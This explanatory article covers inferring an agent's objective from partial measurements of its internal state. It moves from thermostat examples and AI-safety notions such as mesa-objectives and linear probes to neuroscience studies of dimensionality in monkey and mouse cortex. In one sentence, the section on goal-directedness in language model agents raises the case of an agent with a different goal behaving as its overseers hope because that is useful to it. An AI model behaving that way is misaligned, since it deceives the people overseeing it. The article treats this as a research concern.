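# Inferring an agent's objective from partial measurements of its internal state

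## What is measured and what is inferred

Inferring an agent's objective from partial measurements of its internal state means working out what a system is trying to bring about from a record of only some of what happens inside it. The system may be an animal's brain or an artificial neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers adjusted during training. The problem arises in neuroscience, where electrodes and microscopes reach only a small sample of cells, and in AI safety research, where developers want to know what a model pursues before they rely on it. In both fields, observers must use a recording of limited length, usually from only some of the system's parts, to answer a question about the whole system.

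A unit is one measurable component of such a system: a neuron in a brain, or a neuron or channel in an artificial network. The observed fraction is the number of recorded units divided by the number of units in the system. Primary motor cortex, a brain region that drives voluntary movement, has tens of millions of neurons according to *Estimating the dimensionality of the manifold underlying multi-electrode neural recordings*, so recording about a hundred of them in a monkey gives an observed fraction below one in a hundred thousand. For a language model, the fraction can be one because its developers can log every unit.

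### States, trajectories and principal components

Consider a system of three neurons, A, B and C. At any moment each fires at some rate, and the three rates together make up the system's state. Ebitz and Hayden (2021), in *The population doctrine revolution in cognitive neurophysiology*, describe the usual way to picture this state, as a point in a space with one axis per neuron (the state space). As the rates change, the point traces a path called the trajectory.

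Suppose A and B fire in a steady rhythm, a quarter of a cycle out of step, while C slowly speeds up. The trajectory is then a corkscrew that circles in the A and B directions and climbs in the C direction. An observer who records only A and B (an observed fraction of two thirds) sees the corkscrew from directly above, as a circle. The system appears to keep returning to the same state, even though C has changed. A system in which C never changed would produce the same circle, so recording more laps cannot distinguish the two. This inference problem lacks identifiability, the property that the available data, however plentiful, fit only one answer.

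Dimensionality is the number of independent directions in state space along which the activity varies. It is three for the corkscrew and two for the circle. In real recordings it is often far below the number of units, because neurons tend to rise and fall together. Principal component analysis (PCA) is the standard way to exploit this. The first principal component is the direction in state space along which the recorded points spread out most. The second is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to the first, and so on. If two neurons vary equally and their rates have a correlation of 0.8, the points form a long thin cloud along the diagonal. The diagonal carries 90% of the variance (the usual measure of spread) and the direction across it carries the other 10%, so a point's position along the diagonal captures most of the variation in both rates. In a three-neuron example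 that Ebitz and Hayden plot, the first component accounts for 73% of the variance and the first two for 93%, so a two-dimensional plot of those data loses little.

Those percentages are easy to over-read because they are shares of the variance in the *recorded* units only. In PCA on the circle above, two components explain 100% of that variance, even though C is missing. PCA also ignores the order in which the points occurred, and it ranks directions by how much activity varies along them, which need not match how much they matter to behaviour. Its axes are also straight, which matters when activity lies on a curved surface. *Neural manifolds*, an explanatory article in The Transmitter about the surfaces on which neural activity seems to stay, gives the example of activity that lies on a bowl. Three straight axes are needed to contain the bowl, but two numbers are enough to locate the state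 on its surface. The article calls three the embedding dimensionality and two the intrinsic dimensionality. A claim that activity is "low-dimensional" means little unless the reader knows which of the two is meant.

### State, mechanism and objective

A household thermostat is a simple example. One wire runs from it to the furnace and carries a voltage whenever the thermostat signals the furnace to turn on. An observer uses a meter to record the voltage on that wire for a week and can see nothing else.

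The current state, or at least a part of it, is the easy target. Voltage means that the furnace should be on now.

The mechanism is the set of interactions that produces the voltage pattern. A metal strip may bend as it cools and close a contact, or there may be no thermostat, only a clock that closes the contact for ten minutes in every half hour. In a week of steady weather, the two could produce much the same meter readings.

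Then there is the objective, what the system's behaviour is organised to bring about: a room at 20°C, say. Here the trouble is worse than it looks, because the observer can know the mechanism perfectly and still not get the number. A house loses heat in proportion to the difference between indoor and outdoor temperature, so the fraction of time the furnace must run is roughly

$$f = \frac{k\,(T_{\text{set}} - T_{\text{out}})}{P},$$

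where $k$ is the rate of heat loss per degree and $P$ is the output of the furnace. A setting of 20°C with 5°C outdoors gives exactly the same $f$ as a setting of 25°C with 10°C outdoors. The wire alone cannot separate them. But if the observer also logs the outdoor temperature through a spell of changeable weather, $f$ plotted against $T_{\text{out}}$ falls on a straight line, and the line reaches zero where $T_{\text{out}}$ equals the setting. (This assumes that nobody touches the dial and that nothing else heats the house. A clock would give a flat line.) One well-chosen extra measurement does what a longer recording of the wire could not.

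Finding a thermostat's setting does not always require knowing how it works, either. Someone who lives in the house can find the setting by reading a thermometer on the wall, without knowing about the metal strip inside the thermostat.

Whether a thermostat has an objective in any serious sense is disputed. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, counts it as a system that achieves a goal result against disturbances, and regards living organisms as equivalent to it in that respect. Others hold that it only behaves as if it were an agent. McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, leave this open and ask when an observer can consistently treat a system as if it had goals and beliefs. They say that describing a system's internal workings and describing its goals are two kinds of explanation of the same behaviour, not rival hypotheses about it. Finding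 the metal strip inside the thermostat therefore neither refutes nor establishes the claim that the thermostat keeps the room at 20°C.

### Three senses of "objective"

People use the word for at least three things, and evidence for one of them is often poor evidence for another.

An agent's "objective" can mean the reward function that best explains its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each outcome, and inverse reinforcement learning methods look for one under which the observed behaviour would make sense. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, call the result of doing this perfectly the behavioural objective. They point out that even a bottle cap has one, which is to behave like a bottle cap. An objective in this sense is part of the observer's model of the behaviour and implies nothing about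 what is inside the agent. In general, more than one reward function will fit the same behaviour.

An objective can also be a target represented inside the system, meaning a part of its internal state that stands for an outcome and that the system uses to select its actions. A thermostat's dial position is a crude example. Hubinger and colleagues describe a much more demanding version, the mesa-objective, which is the internal criterion a trained network uses to score possible outputs or plans as it searches over them.

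In the remaining sense, an objective is a tendency produced by training. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) explains that in reinforcement learning, the reward function supplies feedback during training. Hubinger and colleagues note that the network's output no longer depends on the reward function once training is over. The trained network still has a disposition to act in certain ways, which may or may not match what the reward function scored or involve a represented target. Hubinger and colleagues compare it to a plant, which evolution selected for reproductive fitness but which follows rules of thumb without representing fitness.

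Their toy example shows how the senses of "objective" can differ. An agent trains in mazes where it earns a reward for reaching a door, and every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" explain its behaviour in those mazes equally well, so that behaviour can't show which reward function is correct. Finding out whether the network represents doors, redness, or neither requires examining its internals. Testing the agent in a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, where it has to go towards one or the other, shows which tendency it learned in training. Knowing that the programmers rewarded doors doesn't settle any of these questions.

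Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, think that trying to infer an agent's objective is a mistake, and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Part of their case is that a goal can be described at many levels of detail. A mouse that runs through a maze to a piece of cheese might be after this cheese, any cheese, or an end to hunger. Each of these can be divided further, so no list of candidates is ever complete. That seems right, and it means that any finding about an objective is relative to the alternatives the observer compared. An observer can still test two named alternatives against each other, which is all that the experiment with the blue-doored maze does.

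Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* that there is no established method for reliably attributing goals to language model agents. Behaviour alone can mislead, because an agent that keeps failing to reach an outcome may have the goal but lack the ability, and an agent with some other goal may act as its overseers hope because doing so is useful to it.

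### How a measurement can be partial

Too few units is the familiar case. Levina, Priesemann and Zierenberg (2022), in *Tackling the subsampling problem to infer collective properties from limited data*, write the full system as a trajectory of $M$ components,

$$\mathbf{x}^M(t) = (x_1(t), \dots, x_M(t)),$$

of which the observer has only $N$, with $N$ much smaller than $M$. Recording some of the units and drawing conclusions about all of them is subsampling. It is a different problem from recording all the units at only some moments, and it has a different cure. A longer recording makes an estimate from $N$ units steadier, but the estimate may settle on the wrong value, because the error comes from which units are absent. The choice of units matters too. A random sample is at least designed to be representative. A window, meaning every unit inside one small region, gives good local detail,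 but the region may be unlike the rest. Much of neuroscience works with something closer to a window, because a microscope sees what is in its field of view and an electrode picks up the cells near its tip.

A recording can also cover too few situations. A meter on the thermostat's wire in July shows a flat trace for every plausible setting. Ebitz and Hayden point out that in laboratory tasks, an animal that chooses left or right from a single piece of information needs only one dimension to hold the evidence. The states it visits during the task may therefore be a small part of the states it is capable of. The problem is worse for an objective that stays fixed throughout the recording. It contributes nothing to the variance, so PCA will not show it even when the observer has recorded the units that hold it.

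An observer who records an agent without intervening learns only how its internal units, surroundings and behaviour are correlated. Several causal structures can produce the same correlations, so even a complete recording may not be enough to tell which one is present.

Artificial networks remove much of this difficulty. A researcher who holds the model can record every unit, run the model on any input (though never on all of them) and change any part of it. This gives her a huge table of unlabeled numbers, and she can't label them by inspecting units one at a time. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) reports that single neurons in both artificial and biological networks seem to respond to several unrelated kinds of feature. Recording every unit can therefore still leave the measurement partial in the way that matters, because the observer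 cannot interpret the numbers.

### Probes and interventions

A linear probe is a linear classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a chosen variable from a system's activity. She runs the system on many inputs, labels each input with the value of the variable, records the activity $h$, and fits the weights $W$ and the offset $b$ in

$$\hat{y} = g(W h + b),$$

where $g$ turns the weighted sum into a prediction $\hat{y}$. Then she checks the predictions on inputs that she held back from the fitting.

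If the probe does well, the activity contains information about the variable in a form that a weighted sum can extract. If it does badly, the information may be absent, or it may be there in another form. For example, the rates of neurons A and B determine whether both are high or both low, rather than one high and one low, but no weighted sum of the rates can distinguish these cases. A more flexible probe could, but *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) notes that a powerful enough probe may solve the labelling task by itself, in which case its success reflects the probe more than the system.

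Even a genuine probing success is a modest result. The decoded variable may account for only a small share of the activity's variance, as *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (2026) stresses. *Decodable but Not Actionable* (2026) lists another possibility, that the variable was already in the input. This matters especially for objectives, because if a model's instructions state the goal, it is unsurprising that a probe can find the goal in the model's activity. A probe also finds only a variable that someone thought to label and that takes different values across the recording. An observer who probes for an objective therefore needs a guess at what the objective might be, and cases in which it differs.

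Above all, a probe does not show that the system *uses* the information. Suppose the thermostat has a small display that shows the room temperature. A probe on the wire to the display will read the temperature almost perfectly, but cutting that wire would not affect the heating. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) calls such information "leftover" when it is found in a network. Ebitz and Hayden raise the same possibility for the brain. Researchers can decode the value of an option from signals in many brain regions, but those signals may be only a by-product of making the choice. Sharkey and colleagues conclude that researchers should use probes only to generate hypotheses about which parts matter, and should confirm those hypotheses by other means.

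The other method is usually an intervention, in which a researcher changes the activity of chosen units and observes the effect on behaviour. In a neural network, she can erase a variable from the activity, copy activity from one run into another to see whether the output follows it (activation patching), or add a chosen pattern to push behaviour in some direction (steering). If behaviour changes as the hypothesis predicts, the system was using those units, or at least its behaviour can be changed through them. If behaviour doesn't change, that is weaker evidence that the system wasn't using them, because other units may do the same job and hide the loss.

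Showing that an agent uses an internal state does not show that the state represents its objective. In a thermostat set to 20°C, holding the furnace contact closed makes the furnace run, which proves that the contact controls the furnace but gives no information about the 20°C target. If the room settles at 23°C after the dial is turned to 23, that is evidence that the dial position represents a target.

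An observer can also disturb the system's surroundings instead of its internals. *To Mix or Not To Mix?* describes one such procedure, the Test for the Controlled Variable. The observer guesses which variable the system is holding steady, pushes that variable off its value, and looks for behaviour that cancels the push. If someone opens a window in January, a thermostat will run the furnace for longer and bring the temperature back towards its old level, whereas a clock controlling the furnace will not. More than one guess can fit the same result. The open window does not show whether the thermostat is controlling the temperature of the room or that of its own metal strip. A lamp placed under the thermostat separates the two guesses, because it keeps the strip warm, so the furnace stays off and the room goes cold.

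## A hundred neurons in a reaching monkey

Neuroscientists often record a hundred or so neurons from a brain region that contains many millions, and then describe what the whole region is doing. In *A theory of multineuronal dimensionality, dynamics and measurement*, Gao, Trautmann and colleagues (2017) argue that this often works, even though leaving out one neuron in three can hide a direction of change. They give formulas for when it should work.

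Their data came from two macaques, H and G. On each trial the monkey reached from a central point to one of eight targets around it, while electrodes recorded from its motor and premotor cortex. The recordings contained 109 separate neurons in monkey H and 42 in monkey G. Gao and colleagues put macaque motor cortex at roughly 500 million neurons, so the observed fraction was about one in five million for H and one in twelve million for G. (Estimates for primary motor cortex alone run to tens of millions. The argument barely depends on which figure is right, because the total enters only through its logarithm.)

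For each target, they averaged every neuron's firing rate over all the trials to that target, about 145 trials in monkey H and 220 in monkey G. The average covered 600 milliseconds around the start of the movement. Then, at every moment, they subtracted the average over all eight targets. This left eight trajectories, one per target, in a state space with 109 axes for monkey H and 42 for monkey G. The trajectories therefore show only how activity differs between reaches.

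A picture built from so few neurons could have too few dimensions, or the right number but the wrong shape.

### Counting dimensions

To count dimensions, Gao and colleagues use the participation ratio. PCA gives the variance $\mu_i$ along each principal component, and the participation ratio is

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \mu_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \mu_i^2}.$$

The ratio is 1 if one component carries all the variance and $M$ if $M$ components carry equal shares. Unequal shares give a value in between, usually not a whole number. For example, two components with 90% and 10% of the variance give $1/(0.9^2 + 0.1^2) \approx 1.2$. For patterns of variance typical of neural data, an observer who keeps as many components as the participation ratio captures about 80 to 90% of the variance.

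The ratio was 7.1 for monkey H and 4.6 for monkey G. It counts straight axes, so it measures embedding dimensionality. A reach in this task has two parameters, time and direction, so the trajectories lie on an intrinsically two-dimensional surface (the manifold). In monkey H's state space, that surface bends through about seven dimensions.

Seven dimensions from 109 neurons is a typical result. In 20 published experiments on insects, rodents and macaques, Gao and colleagues found that far fewer dimensions than neurons accounted for a large share of the variance. To judge whether this means the circuits are doing something simple, they first ask how many dimensions the activity *could* have had.

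### How many dimensions a reach allows

Neighbouring moments in a reach have similar activity, which limits how fast the trajectory can turn. The function $e^{-(t-s)^2/\tau^2}$ fits the correlation between the population's activity at times $t$ and $s$ well in these data. Here $\tau$, the autocorrelation time, is roughly how long the activity takes to change appreciably. A reach of duration $T$ contains about $T/\tau$ such intervals, and in each one the trajectory can bend into a new dimension.

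The exact constant takes a little algebra. PCA usually starts from a table of how each pair of neurons varies together. A table $C$ of how similar the population's activity is at each pair of *moments* has the same nonzero eigenvalues, up to scale, and therefore gives the same participation ratio:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_a C_{aa}\right)^2}{\sum_{a,b} C_{ab}^2}.$$

The numerator involves only each moment's similarity to itself. Every correlated pair of different moments adds to the denominator and lowers the count. If $T$ is much longer than $\tau$, the numerator is proportional to $T^2$ and the denominator to

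$$T\int_{-\infty}^{\infty} e^{-2u^2/\tau^2}\,du = T\tau\sqrt{\pi/2},$$

which gives $\mathrm{PR} = \sqrt{2/\pi}\;T/\tau$, or about $0.8\,T/\tau$. (An exponential fall-off would change the 0.8 to 1, which hardly matters when the puzzle is a gap of ten or a hundred times.)

The same argument works around the circle of reach directions. The circle is $2\pi$ radians long, and a correlation length $\Delta$ replaces $\tau$. It is roughly how far apart two directions must be before their activity looks different. This gives a factor of $\sqrt{2/\pi}\;2\pi/\Delta$. The trajectories cover the most dimensions if time and direction contribute independently, and then the two numbers multiply:

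$$\mathrm{NTC} = \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{T}{\tau} \times \sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\frac{2\pi}{\Delta} = \frac{4T}{\tau\Delta}.$$

Gao and colleagues call this the neural task complexity (NTC). Their figures for the two monkeys are below, with the factors for time and direction calculated separately.

| | Monkey H | Monkey G |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded neurons, $M$ | 109 | 42 |
| Reach duration, $T$ | 600 ms | 600 ms |
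| Autocorrelation time, $\tau$ | 126 ms | 146 ms |
| Correlation length in direction, $\Delta$ | 1.82 radians | 1.91 radians |
| Factor from time | 3.8 | 3.3 |
| Factor from direction | 2.8 | 2.6 |
| NTC | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Measured dimensionality | 7.1 | 4.6 |

The NTC is a ceiling. Real activity has structure beyond smoothness (a rhythm that returns to the same state, for instance), and the proof consists of removing that structure bit by bit. Gao and colleagues set correlations between distant moments to zero, replace the remaining ones with averages that depend only on how far apart two moments are, and then separate time from direction. Each step leaves the numerator alone and can only shrink the denominator, so the participation ratio can only rise. The activity left at the end has no structure except its smoothness, and its dimensionality is the NTC. The measured dimensionality $D$ therefore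 satisfies

$$D \le \min\{M, \mathrm{NTC}\}.$$

The integral assumes that $T$ is much longer than $\tau$, but for these monkeys $T/\tau$ is less than five. An exact integral over 600 ms raises the ceilings to about 11.4 and 9.5, and the argument still holds.

### Too few neurons, or too simple a task

Comparing $D$ with both $M$ and the NTC distinguishes three cases. If $D$ is close to $M$ and far below the NTC, the number of recorded neurons limits $D$, and recording more would probably reveal more dimensions. If $D$ is close to the NTC and far below $M$, the task limits $D$, and recording more neurons will not reveal more dimensions until the animal does something more complicated. If $D$ is far below both, some property of the circuit confines the activity to fewer dimensions than the task and the smoothness of the activity would allow.

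Gao and colleagues place both monkeys deep in the task-limited regime. That is reasonable for monkey H, whose activity reached 68% of its ceiling. Monkey G's activity reached only 53%, so some other constraint could have had a larger effect on it.

If the task limits dimensionality, discarding neurons should hardly change it. To test this, they varied the ceiling by analysing short pieces of the data, using 100 to 600 ms segments of a single reach or all the reach directions at a single moment. They then randomly discarded neurons, keeping 72 or 36 of monkey H's 109 and 21 of monkey G's 42. Dimensionality rose and fell with the ceiling but barely changed with the number of neurons.

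From this they predict that even a recording of all 500 million neurons would not exceed the ceiling. The test supports the prediction from 36 to 109 neurons, a threefold range. Extending it to 500 million, several million times more, assumes that the unrecorded neurons vary about as smoothly over time and direction as the recorded ones.

The result also changes what low dimensionality means. Ganguli, a Stanford theorist and co-author of the paper, says in the Simons Foundation's *The Dimension Question* that dimensionality reflects both the complexity of the task and the way the brain encodes it. A network's dimensionality can fall well below the ceiling. Gao and colleagues simulated a 400-unit network that amplifies activity as it passes along a hidden chain, so that the patterns at the end of the chain swamp the rest, and it used only 40 dimensions out of an NTC of 102. But a random surface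 with the right smoothness and no other structure reaches the ceiling exactly. Seven dimensions out of a possible ten is therefore compatible with a circuit organised in almost any way, and we can infer very little from it about what the circuit is for.

### Recording as random projection

Getting the number of dimensions right doesn't guarantee the right shape. In the corkscrew example, an observer who recorded neurons A and B saw a circle, because the climb lay entirely along C's axis. If the corkscrew is tilted so that the climb runs partly along all three neurons' axes, recordings from any two of them will show the climb, though somewhat squashed.

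Gao and colleagues generalise this. If the manifold lies at a random angle to the neurons' axes, recording $M$ randomly chosen neurons is equivalent to recording $M$ random weighted sums of *all* the neurons in the region. Mathematicians call the second procedure a random projection and already knew a lot about how much it distorts a shape.

It distorts surprisingly little. Each random weighted sum gives a noisy reading of the distance between two states, and combining $M$ of them reduces the noise. The chance that a given distance comes out wrong by more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ falls exponentially with $M\varepsilon^2$. An observer who wants ten times as many distances to come out right therefore needs only a fixed number of extra readings. This is the idea behind the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which covers a finite set of points. For a smooth manifold, the corresponding condition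 is

$$M \ge \frac{K}{\varepsilon^2}\left(c_1 \log \mathrm{NTC} + c_2 \log N + c_3\right).$$

The error $\varepsilon$ is the worst fractional error in the distance between any two points on the manifold, after correcting for the overall shrinkage that comes from having fewer axes. In the analyses of the monkey data, 95% of random samples had to have an error of at most $\varepsilon$. The number of neurons needed is proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so halving the error takes four times as many.

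$K$ is the number of task parameters, which is two for reaches that vary in time and direction. The NTC stands in for the size and curvature of the manifold, since a long, sharply bending surface has more places where errors can occur. It appears only as a logarithm, so making the task ten times as complex by this measure adds a fixed amount to the bracket.

$N$ is the number of neurons in the whole region. The number of neurons to record depends only on the logarithm of $N$, which makes the method feasible. The natural logarithm of 500 million is about 20 and that of 50 million is about 18, so a tenfold disagreement about the size of motor cortex hardly changes how many neurons to record. *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* (2013) gives the same scaling for random projections in general. The number of projections needed grows linearly with the manifold's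 intrinsic dimensionality and only logarithmically with the dimension of the surrounding space.

The constants $c_1$, $c_2$ and $c_3$ decide whether any of this is useful in practice, and proofs had left them vague. Lahiri, Gao and Ganguli (2016), in *Random projections of random manifolds*, derived bounds that they could compute and check against simulations, and these were tighter than earlier ones by several orders of magnitude. Gao and colleagues also ran simulations, in which the effect of $N$ levelled off once the region had about 10,000 neurons. They propose a simpler rule for large regions,

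$$M \approx \frac{\log \mathrm{NTC} + 3.5K}{\varepsilon^2}.$$

This rule gives an error for the worst pair of points of a little under 30% with monkey H's 109 neurons and about 45% with monkey G's 42. Reducing monkey H's error to 20% would take at least 200 neurons. Most distances will have smaller errors than these, so the figures suggest that a typical recording of a hundred neurons roughly preserves the geometry of the activity, with some noticeable distortion.

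### How well the data matched

Nobody could record all of motor cortex to check the theory, so Gao and colleagues treated the neurons they had as the whole population. They drew random subsets from monkey H's 109 neurons or monkey G's 42 and computed the distortion relative to the full set, repeating this 200 times for each subset size and trajectory duration. As the theory predicts, the number of neurons needed for a given error rose linearly with the logarithm of the duration. At errors of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, a straight line accounted for 95 to 98% of the variation in monkey H and 83 to 93% in monkey G. The numbers were nearly the same when they replaced the subsets with random weighted sums of all the recorded neurons, which the theory describes exactly.

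This is good evidence that activity is spread out enough among the recorded neurons for the theory to apply, but much weaker evidence about the rest of motor cortex. The test chose 50 of the 109 recorded neurons, almost half, and treated all 109 as the truth, although they were themselves a sample of one neuron in five million.

### When a few neurons carry the variable

The random angle is the assumption that does the most work, and sparse coding breaks it. Suppose that only $k$ of the region's $N$ neurons carry some variable, and that an observer records $M$ at random. Each recorded neuron has a probability $1 - k/N$ of not being a carrier, so the probability of missing every carrier is

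$$\left(1 - \frac{k}{N}\right)^M \approx e^{-kM/N}.$$

Suppose that 500,000 of the 500 million neurons in motor cortex, or one in a thousand, carry the variable. With 109 recorded neurons, the exponent is $-0.109$, and the observer has about a 90% chance of recording no carriers. Reducing that chance to 5% requires recording about 3,000 neurons. Only about three of them will be carriers, and nothing will distinguish those from the others.

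When the observer records single neurons, the amount of recording needed no longer grows only logarithmically with the size of the region. If the number of carriers stays at 500,000 and the region doubles in size, the observer has to record twice as many neurons. Random weighted sums of the neurons' activity would avoid this problem, but no electrode records them. As *Statistical mechanics of complex neural systems and high dimensional data* explains, such sums preserve the distances between sparse patterns too, because every sum includes every neuron.

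To measure how sparse activity in motor cortex is, Gao and colleagues divided the activity of the most active neuron at each moment by the length of the population's activity vector. The ratio is 1 if only one neuron is active. It averaged 0.34 in monkey H and 0.27 in a simulated network with randomly spread activity, so the recorded activity is close to random in this respect. In simulations with sparser activity, the logarithmic rule still held but required more neurons. However, the measurement excludes neurons that fired too little for an electrode to detect.

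Gao and colleagues also give a reason to expect brains to spread their activity out. A cortical neuron, like a neuroscientist, samples only part of a large circuit. It must respond to the state of the whole circuit with input from only about 10,000 cells, and evolution may therefore have favoured codes that can be read from a sample. But 10,000 is a hundred times more than an electrode array picks up, so a code can be spread widely enough for the brain's own purposes and still be nearly invisible to the experimenter. For the one-in-a-thousand code above, a neuron with 10,000 random inputs would miss every carrier with a probability of about $e^{-10}$, or one in 20,000.

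### Other ways the sample can mislead

The unrecorded neurons might differ from the recorded ones. Gao and colleagues restrict their theory to a single region where neurons with different roles are well mixed. They think motor, prefrontal and parietal cortex qualify, since most neurons there respond to a mixture of task variables and aren't arranged in an obvious map. If an array covers one patch of a region that does have a map, the formula for the chance of missing a sparse code gives too low a value, because the neurons that carry the code may all lie where there are no electrodes.

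Averaging over trials removes anything that changes from one attempt to the next, such as attention, the example Gao and colleagues give. If a monkey concentrated on some reaches and not on others, the average trajectory would not show it, however accurately the sample captured that trajectory. Averaging lets researchers combine neurons recorded in different sessions, but it restricts the conclusions to what the reaches to a given target have in common.

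The task was also very simple. For reaches to any point on a sphere around the shoulder, Gao and colleagues estimate an NTC of about 25 and say an experimenter would need at least 300 neurons for an error of 20%. That increase is manageable, but each new parameter multiplies the NTC. Ten parameters that each contribute a factor of three would give an NTC of about 59,000, and the number of recorded neurons would again limit the dimensionality. Recordings of a million neurons in mouse cortex now let researchers examine the effect of sample size much more directly.

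### Unsorted spikes

An electrode often picks up several neurons at once. Researchers usually separate them by the shapes of their electrical spikes. This process, called spike sorting, takes hours, and experts often disagree on the results. *Accurate estimation of neural population dynamics without spike sorting* (Trautmann, Stavisky and colleagues, 2019) examines whether studies of whole populations need it. Without sorting, researchers count every spike that crosses a voltage threshold, so each electrode measures the summed activity of a few neurons. If those neurons are a random mixture, the theory of random projections implies that these sums should preserve the trajectories.

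Trautmann and colleagues repeated three published analyses of monkey motor cortex without sorting the spikes by neuron, and the results mostly held. One of the original studies, by Churchland, Cunningham and colleagues, had found that activity rotates through state space during a reach. The plane that best showed the rotation captured 23% of the variance with sorted neurons and 21 to 23% without sorting. Ames and colleagues had studied reaches that the monkey had no time to prepare, and their results were also nearly the same without sorting.

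A finding by Kaufman and colleagues held up less well. They had reported that while a monkey prepares to reach, neural activity varies mainly along directions in state space that don't drive the muscles. Variation along those directions was 5.6 times that along the muscle-driving ones ($p = 0.021$). With unsorted spikes, the ratio fell to 3.8 at the most permissive threshold ($p = 0.048$) and to about 2 at two stricter thresholds, where it was no longer statistically significant ($p = 0.27$ and $0.55$). Trautmann and colleagues suspect a lack of statistical power and count the result as a replication. The effect has the same direction at every threshold, but the conclusion is shaky because its statistical significance depends on which threshold is used.

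They also derived a scaling law for the error. With $C$ different conditions, each producing a trajectory of duration $T$, the squared distortion should be proportional to $\frac{1}{M}\ln\frac{CT}{\tau}$, where $M$ is now the number of electrode channels. Both the recordings and the simulations followed this pattern, although the slope differed between datasets. In the simulations, distortions were large only when neurons on the same electrode had opposite responses that cancelled out, and Trautmann and colleagues did not see this cancellation in the real data. They found that closely spaced channels on a newer type of probe often pick up the same neurons, so a channel count can overstate the number of independent measurements.

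As a further check, Trautmann and colleagues used only the spikes that sorting had discarded, many of which come from neurons whose signals are too faint to isolate. The trajectories looked much the same, so in this dataset, neurons missing from the original sample did resemble those in it. But all of these neurons were close to an electrode, and as they acknowledge, if the electrodes record one kind of neuron more readily than others, sorted and unsorted data will have the same bias.

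### The shape of activity in a task someone else chose

Recordings from the hundred neurons show fairly accurately the trajectory that motor cortex activity follows, on average, while a monkey reaches to eight places. An observer could use this trajectory to work out which way the monkey is reaching, which is part of its current state. Inferring the mechanism behind the activity is harder, because even a correct trajectory can suggest the wrong mechanism.

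The experimenters already knew what the monkey was supposed to do, because they chose the eight targets and labelled every trial with one of them. The manifold's two coordinates, time and direction, were also part of their design. The analysis does not test *why* the monkey reaches. The monkey might represent its goal as touching the target or as getting a reward that follows, and its hand would go to the same place either way. If the neural activity behind that goal is the same for all eight targets, subtracting the average over targets removes it before the dimensions are counted. Recording more neurons would not help, because the same subtraction would remove it from them too.

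## A million neurons in the mouse cortex

In *Simultaneous, cortex-wide and cellular-resolution neuronal population dynamics reveal an unbounded scaling*, Manley, Demas and colleagues (2024) recorded one million neurons in mice, about ten thousand times as many as in the monkey study. The number of dimensions kept growing with the number of neurons, which suggests that a hundred neurons don't give a fair picture.

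Demas, Manley and colleagues had introduced the microscope in *High-speed, cortex-wide volumetric recording of neuroactivity at cellular resolution* (2021). It images neurons across the cortex nearly simultaneously, and fast enough to show fluctuations shorter than a second. The mice had no task. According to Rockefeller University's *Innovative microscopy tech answers fundamental questions*, they ran on a treadmill or groomed as they pleased while cameras filmed them from several angles.

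About half of the variance lay in sixteen dimensions related to behaviour. The rest lay in thousands of others, and more than 90% of all the dimensions were unrelated to the animals' spontaneous movements or to sensory input. The activity patterns in these dimensions extended across the cortex without clustering in any one region.

### Separating shared activity from noise

Manley and colleagues used shared variance component analysis (SVCA), which finds activity shared between two halves of the neurons, to estimate how many of a million possible dimensions are real. PCA can't show this because it assigns every fluctuation, including camera noise, to some component.

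The analyst divides the neurons into two groups in different parts of the tissue, and divides the recording into training and test periods. In the training data, she finds a weighted sum of each group's activity so that the two sums vary together as strongly as possible. She then finds the next strongest pair of sums, at right angles to the first, and so on. She applies the same weights to the test data and measures how strongly each pair still varies together.

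Noise that is private to one neuron can't make the two groups vary together, and a pattern that arose by chance in the training data will usually vanish in the test data, leaving a signal that both groups carry.

A simple case shows why the count depends on the number of neurons. Suppose that each group has $n$ neurons, and that every neuron carries the same weak signal with variance $a^2$, plus private noise with variance 1. When the analyst adds up a group, the signal's variance grows as $n^2$ and the noise's only as $n$. The correlation between the two groups' sums is therefore

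$$R = \frac{a^2 n}{1 + a^2 n}.$$

If the signal is one ten-thousandth as strong as the noise, $R$ is about 1% with 100 neurons in each group, 50% with 10,000 and 98% with 500,000. These figures assume that the analyst already knows the right weights, which take a long recording to find. A bigger recording can therefore raise weaker signals above the noise and reveal more dimensions, even if the new neurons carry no new signals. The curve was still rising at a million neurons, but it may level off in larger recordings.

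### Whether a hundred neurons can still suffice

The two studies mostly don't conflict, because they measured different things.

The formula that Gao and colleagues derived sets a ceiling of about ten dimensions for the monkeys, which made one kind of movement lasting 600 milliseconds. For an hour of activity with an autocorrelation time of one second, the time factor in that formula allows about 2,900 dimensions. Thousands of dimensions in a freely behaving mouse are therefore consistent with the theory.

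Other recordings suggest that the laboratory task affects the dimensionality of neural activity. Mazzucato, Fontanini and La Camera (2016), in *Stimuli Reduce the Dimensionality of Cortical Activity*, found that as they included more neurons, dimensionality in the sensory cortex of rats grew faster between trials than during a stimulus. In *Motor Cortical Computations Underlying Natural Dexterous Movement in Freely Flying Bats*, the first ten principal components explained only about half the variance in motor cortex activity on one flight path. That analysis averaged over similar wingbeats, so noise in single wingbeats is unlikely to account for all the extra dimensions.

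But averaging over about 145 reaches, as was done for monkey H, leaves only 0.7% of the variance of a signal that varies independently from one reach to the next. A mouse behaving spontaneously has no trials to average, so all of its changing internal states stay in the data.

The studies also measured dimensionality differently. Suppose 16 components share half the variance equally and 400 others share the other half equally. The participation ratio is about 62. If 4,000 components share that second half instead, the number of dimensions rises almost tenfold, but the participation ratio rises only to 64. The ratio weights dimensions by their variance, so adding thousands of small ones barely changes it.

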